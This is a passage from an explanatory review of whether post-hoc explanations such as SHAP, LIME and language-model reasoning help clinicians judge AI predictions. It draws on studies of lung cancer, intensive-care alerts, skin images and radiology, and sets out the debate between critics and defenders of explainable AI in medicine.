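The share of the improvement that came from SHAP is unknown, because the doctors never saw the model's prediction without it. They also made their second prediction after looking at the same patient again, which alone might have helped a little. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) was better designed to measure the effect of explanations. Its 116 clinicians diagnosed images first without help, then with the AI system's diagnoses, and finally with both its diagnoses and its explanations.

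In the lung cancer study, the doctors adopted 74.5% of the model's correct suggestions, but the experts also followed 72.2% of the incorrect ones and the other doctors 63.6%. If the SHAP charts had made errors easy to recognise, the doctors would probably have followed far fewer incorrect suggestions. The experts in the simulated ward rejected most unsafe advice, but they could compare an extreme dose with normal practice. Doctors have no similarly obvious way to spot a wrong forecast about immunotherapy.

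The doctors in this case used a logistic regression and a Cox model, which are both transparent, so an unfaithful surrogate of a deep network can't be the reason. Even when an explanation is accurate, a weak model's prediction is still weak. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, the model that predicted cancer control from clinical data scored 0.71 on test patients from the hospitals that had supplied its training data and 0.55 on patients from another hospital.

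The tool also made the doctors agree with each other more. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the score for the two groups rose from 0.11 to 0.48. Doctors also agree when they follow the same wrong suggestion, so a hospital could mistake higher agreement for better judgement.

### Conflicting explanations of a correct alert

Explanation methods often disagree because they measure different things or use random samples. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units to find out how much this disagreement bothers clinicians.

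The researchers showed clinicians alerts from a system that predicts up to eight hours ahead when a patient's vital signs will become dangerous. Each alert came with two lists of three reasons, each list produced by a different method. For one patient, the vital sign that later triggered the alarm was at the top of the first list and missing from the second. For another patient, the right vital sign was on both lists but in different positions.

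The conflict did not greatly concern the clinicians as long as the alert was accurate. This makes sense if they treat an alert as a prompt to examine the patient, because they will then measure the vital signs themselves and a poor list of reasons does little harm.

But the researchers had chosen only correct alerts, and a clinician on a real ward doesn't know whether an alert is correct when it appears. The interviews can't show whether conflicting reasons from two methods for a false alert would be a useful warning or a waste of time. They also recorded what participants said they would do, and none of those who had used decision support had used an AI-based version.

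The participants valued explanations most when a tool was new or a case was unfamiliar, and expected to need them less with experience. They wanted explanations that were plausible and matched their own reasoning. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals similarly praised SHAP for agreeing with what they expected. One said that a blood marker of heart strain "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". This professional was judging plausibility, and doctors have no reason to reconsider a first guess when the chart agrees with it.

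### Skin images and X-rays

Explanations have mixed effects in image diagnosis too. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Zewe (2026) reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that participants saw either a prediction with a confidence level and no explanation, or a prediction with similar images, a heatmap or reasons written by a language model. The physicians did best without an explanation.

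According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), physicians' accuracy improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with the written reasons. The difference was not statistically significant, so the study does not establish that the reasons made physicians less accurate, but it also shows no sign that they improved accuracy. The reasons did make physicians' confidence correspond better to whether they were right. A doctor who knows when to be unsure can ask for a second opinion, a benefit that a measure of accuracy would not capture.

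Written reasons had a much stronger effect on lay people than on physicians. When the system was right, lay people's accuracy rose by 13.4% with the reasons, more than with the prediction alone. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with the reasons and by 14.6% without them. Physicians resisted wrong advice better, although Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* notes that clinical training does not completely remove the persuasive effect. Training may not account for the whole difference between the groups, because lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous while physicians listed possible diagnoses.

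Spitzer and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for doctors in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 radiologists to see one of three versions of GPT-4's advice on cases that combined text and images: a single diagnosis, five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2% more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis alone and 9.7% more accurate than those who saw the list of five.

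This is the best evidence here that an explanation can improve doctors' decisions, because the researchers knew the right diagnoses and tested the advice with and without reasoning. The improvement over giving the diagnosis alone is only just statistically significant. The reasoning may also have helped for reasons unrelated to how the model works. If it says that a shadow has a smooth edge, a radiologist can check the image and use that observation in reaching a diagnosis, whether or not GPT-4 relied on it. A doctor can't check the numbers in a SHAP chart for a risk score in this way.

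### The argument against post-hoc explanations

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) and *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) argue that medicine should not rely on post-hoc explanations. Together, they argue roughly that a post-hoc explanation only approximates the model, so a clinician cannot use it to establish that one prediction deserves trust. The explanation may still persuade the clinician, which makes it a safety risk. On this view, hospitals should base their trust on thorough validation, testing how well the model performs on new patients.

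Two replies appeared in 2025. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring), the preprint of the defence discussed in the previous section, argues that approximate explanations can improve understanding, make teams of clinicians and AI systems more accurate, and help clinicians justify decisions. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues) answers seven common criticisms and concludes that none is a decisive reason to give up on explanations.

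Both sides accept that post-hoc explanations are approximations, but they disagree about whether this makes the explanations useless. Babic and colleagues call the understanding these explanations provide "ersatz". Hatherley and colleagues respond with their comparison to human colleagues, described earlier, and with a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when heatmaps accompanied the AI system's advice. Spitzer's result also supports Hatherley and colleagues, because the step-by-step reasoning helped even though it was not guaranteed to be faithful.

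So the critics can't conclude from poor faithfulness alone that an explanation won't improve decisions. But both successful experiments used images, where a doctor can look at the place or feature the explanation mentions. None of the experiments on laboratory values or vital signs found that SHAP or a list of important inputs made doctors more accurate than the advice alone. These experiments weren't designed to detect such an effect, so it remains possible.

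Hatherley and colleagues claim that explanations help users predict how a model will respond to different inputs, and cite a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin. A doctor who could do this would understand something real about the model, but none of the studies of clinicians above tested this ability. A list of contributions can also lead a doctor to predict the model's response wrongly when inputs interact, as they did for the invented patient in the section on LIME.

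### Can an explanation show that one prediction is right?

Ghassemi and colleagues think explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour but not for judging individual predictions. A user who sees one explanation has to decide by intuition whether it makes sense.

Cinà and colleagues reply that this objection applies mainly to images. A pixel has no meaning on its own, so a heatmap over a kidney doesn't show whether the model recognised the kidney. Inputs from a health record, such as body mass index and glucose, have clear meanings, so a clinician may be able to judge whether the output is sensible when an explanation singles them out. The clinician could also distrust a prediction because the explanation presents a worrying laboratory result as harmless.

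This reply is correct about what the inputs mean, but a doctor still can't check how much each one should count, as with the creatinine result in the section on retinal scans. A doctor can also be wrong to distrust a prediction because the explanation gives a worrying result little weight, since LIME can give a coefficient near zero to an input the model uses.

The experiments give the reply little support. The lung cancer doctors had a readable model, clinical inputs identified by name, and SHAP charts, which is close to the best case Cinà and colleagues describe, but they still followed most of the wrong suggestions. In the simulated ward, the doctors rejected unsafe advice but did not clearly pay more attention to the explanations. Neither experiment had a group without explanations, so the doctors might have done even worse without them. But on the present evidence, a hospital shouldn't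 rely on an attribution to reveal a wrong prediction.

Using explanations to spot mistyped values, as the introduction suggested, is more promising because the doctor is checking the input, which has a right answer, rather than how the model used it. None of these experiments included mistyped values, so it is unknown how often doctors would notice them.

### Do explanations make doctors too trusting?

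The most direct evidence for the critics' claim about persuasion comes from lay people, whose accuracy fell more after wrong advice when it came with written reasons. The evidence for doctors is weaker. Explanations made them more likely to accept advice about blood products but not about sepsis doses, and the doctors in the skin study were hard to mislead.

Hatherley and colleagues agree that explanations can encourage too much reliance, but point out that explanations from human colleagues can too. They ask why critics hold software to a higher standard. One reason is that the same misleading chart could appear for thousands of patients in many hospitals. Another is that a doctor can question a colleague and learn over time how far to trust that person.

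They also suggest that software could reduce the risk by making doctors wait 30 seconds or record their own judgement before seeing the advice, which might encourage them to think the case through. The skin study supports this, because people who saw the explanation before making a diagnosis deferred more to the system. But recording a judgement first is not enough, since the lung cancer doctors did so and still followed most of the wrong suggestions.

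### Validation and justification

The critics want trust to rest on validation because a doctor needs to know whether to believe a model's output, and an explanation describes only how the model reached it. Cinà and colleagues call the choice between explanation and validation a false dichotomy. They agree that explanations can't replace validation, but argue that developers can use them to reject implausible models before starting an expensive trial. The pneumonia project supports this point, since validation alone would have missed the asthma pattern. This is a reason to give explanations to developers, but it doesn't show that explanations help doctors at the bedside.

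Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining post-hoc explanations with information about who built a system, how they tested it and where it is known to fail. A doctor could then give a patient better grounds for following the system's advice. Most of those grounds would come from the testing, though, which a doctor could explain without a SHAP chart. No experiment described here measured whether a chart improved the justification that doctors gave to patients or colleagues.

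Validation is also limited at the bedside because it normally produces an average over many patients. A model that is right 90% of the time overall may be right 98% of the time for one kind of patient and 60% for another, and doctors need to know which kind they are treating.

### Showing how the system did on similar patients

Software can report how accurate a system was for similar past cases instead of explaining its prediction. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of presenting an AI system's performance. Stating the system's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing its performance on similar past cases did, especially when the system was confident but wrong.

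The participants made better decisions but did not report understanding the system any better. Gurney and colleagues conclude that people learn how much to trust a system by seeing how it performs rather than through explanation. The abstract does not describe the participants as clinicians, so the result still needs testing with doctors making real clinical decisions.

Suppose a network gives a patient a 23% chance of dying within thirty days. Software using this method would search past records for the 40 most similar patients with about the same predicted risk. If 14 of them, or 35%, had died within thirty days, this suggests that the network underestimates the risk for such patients. The comparison helps the doctor judge how accurate the prediction is, which a list of contributions does not, and it doesn't depend on a faithful description of the network's calculation.

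This differs from the similar-patient explanations in Hou and Wang's survey, which showed only past patients who had the predicted outcome, a selection that makes any prediction look well supported. The intensive care doctors in the simulated ward also saw influential past cases, and rated them much lower than the other explanations, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. Neither display showed how often the system had been right.

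Small datasets are a problem here too. With 14 deaths among 40 patients, the true rate could plausibly be from about 22% to 50%, so the network's 23% might still be correct. Including more patients would narrow the range but add less similar ones. The developer also has to decide what counts as similar, as with LIME's neighbourhood. Matching on age and diagnosis might find the right group for one prediction but miss the important difference for another.

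The record of past cases also reflects the care those patients received. In the pneumonia project, the software would have found earlier patients with asthma and reported that the network had correctly predicted their low risk, which would have made a doctor more confident in sending the next patient with asthma home.
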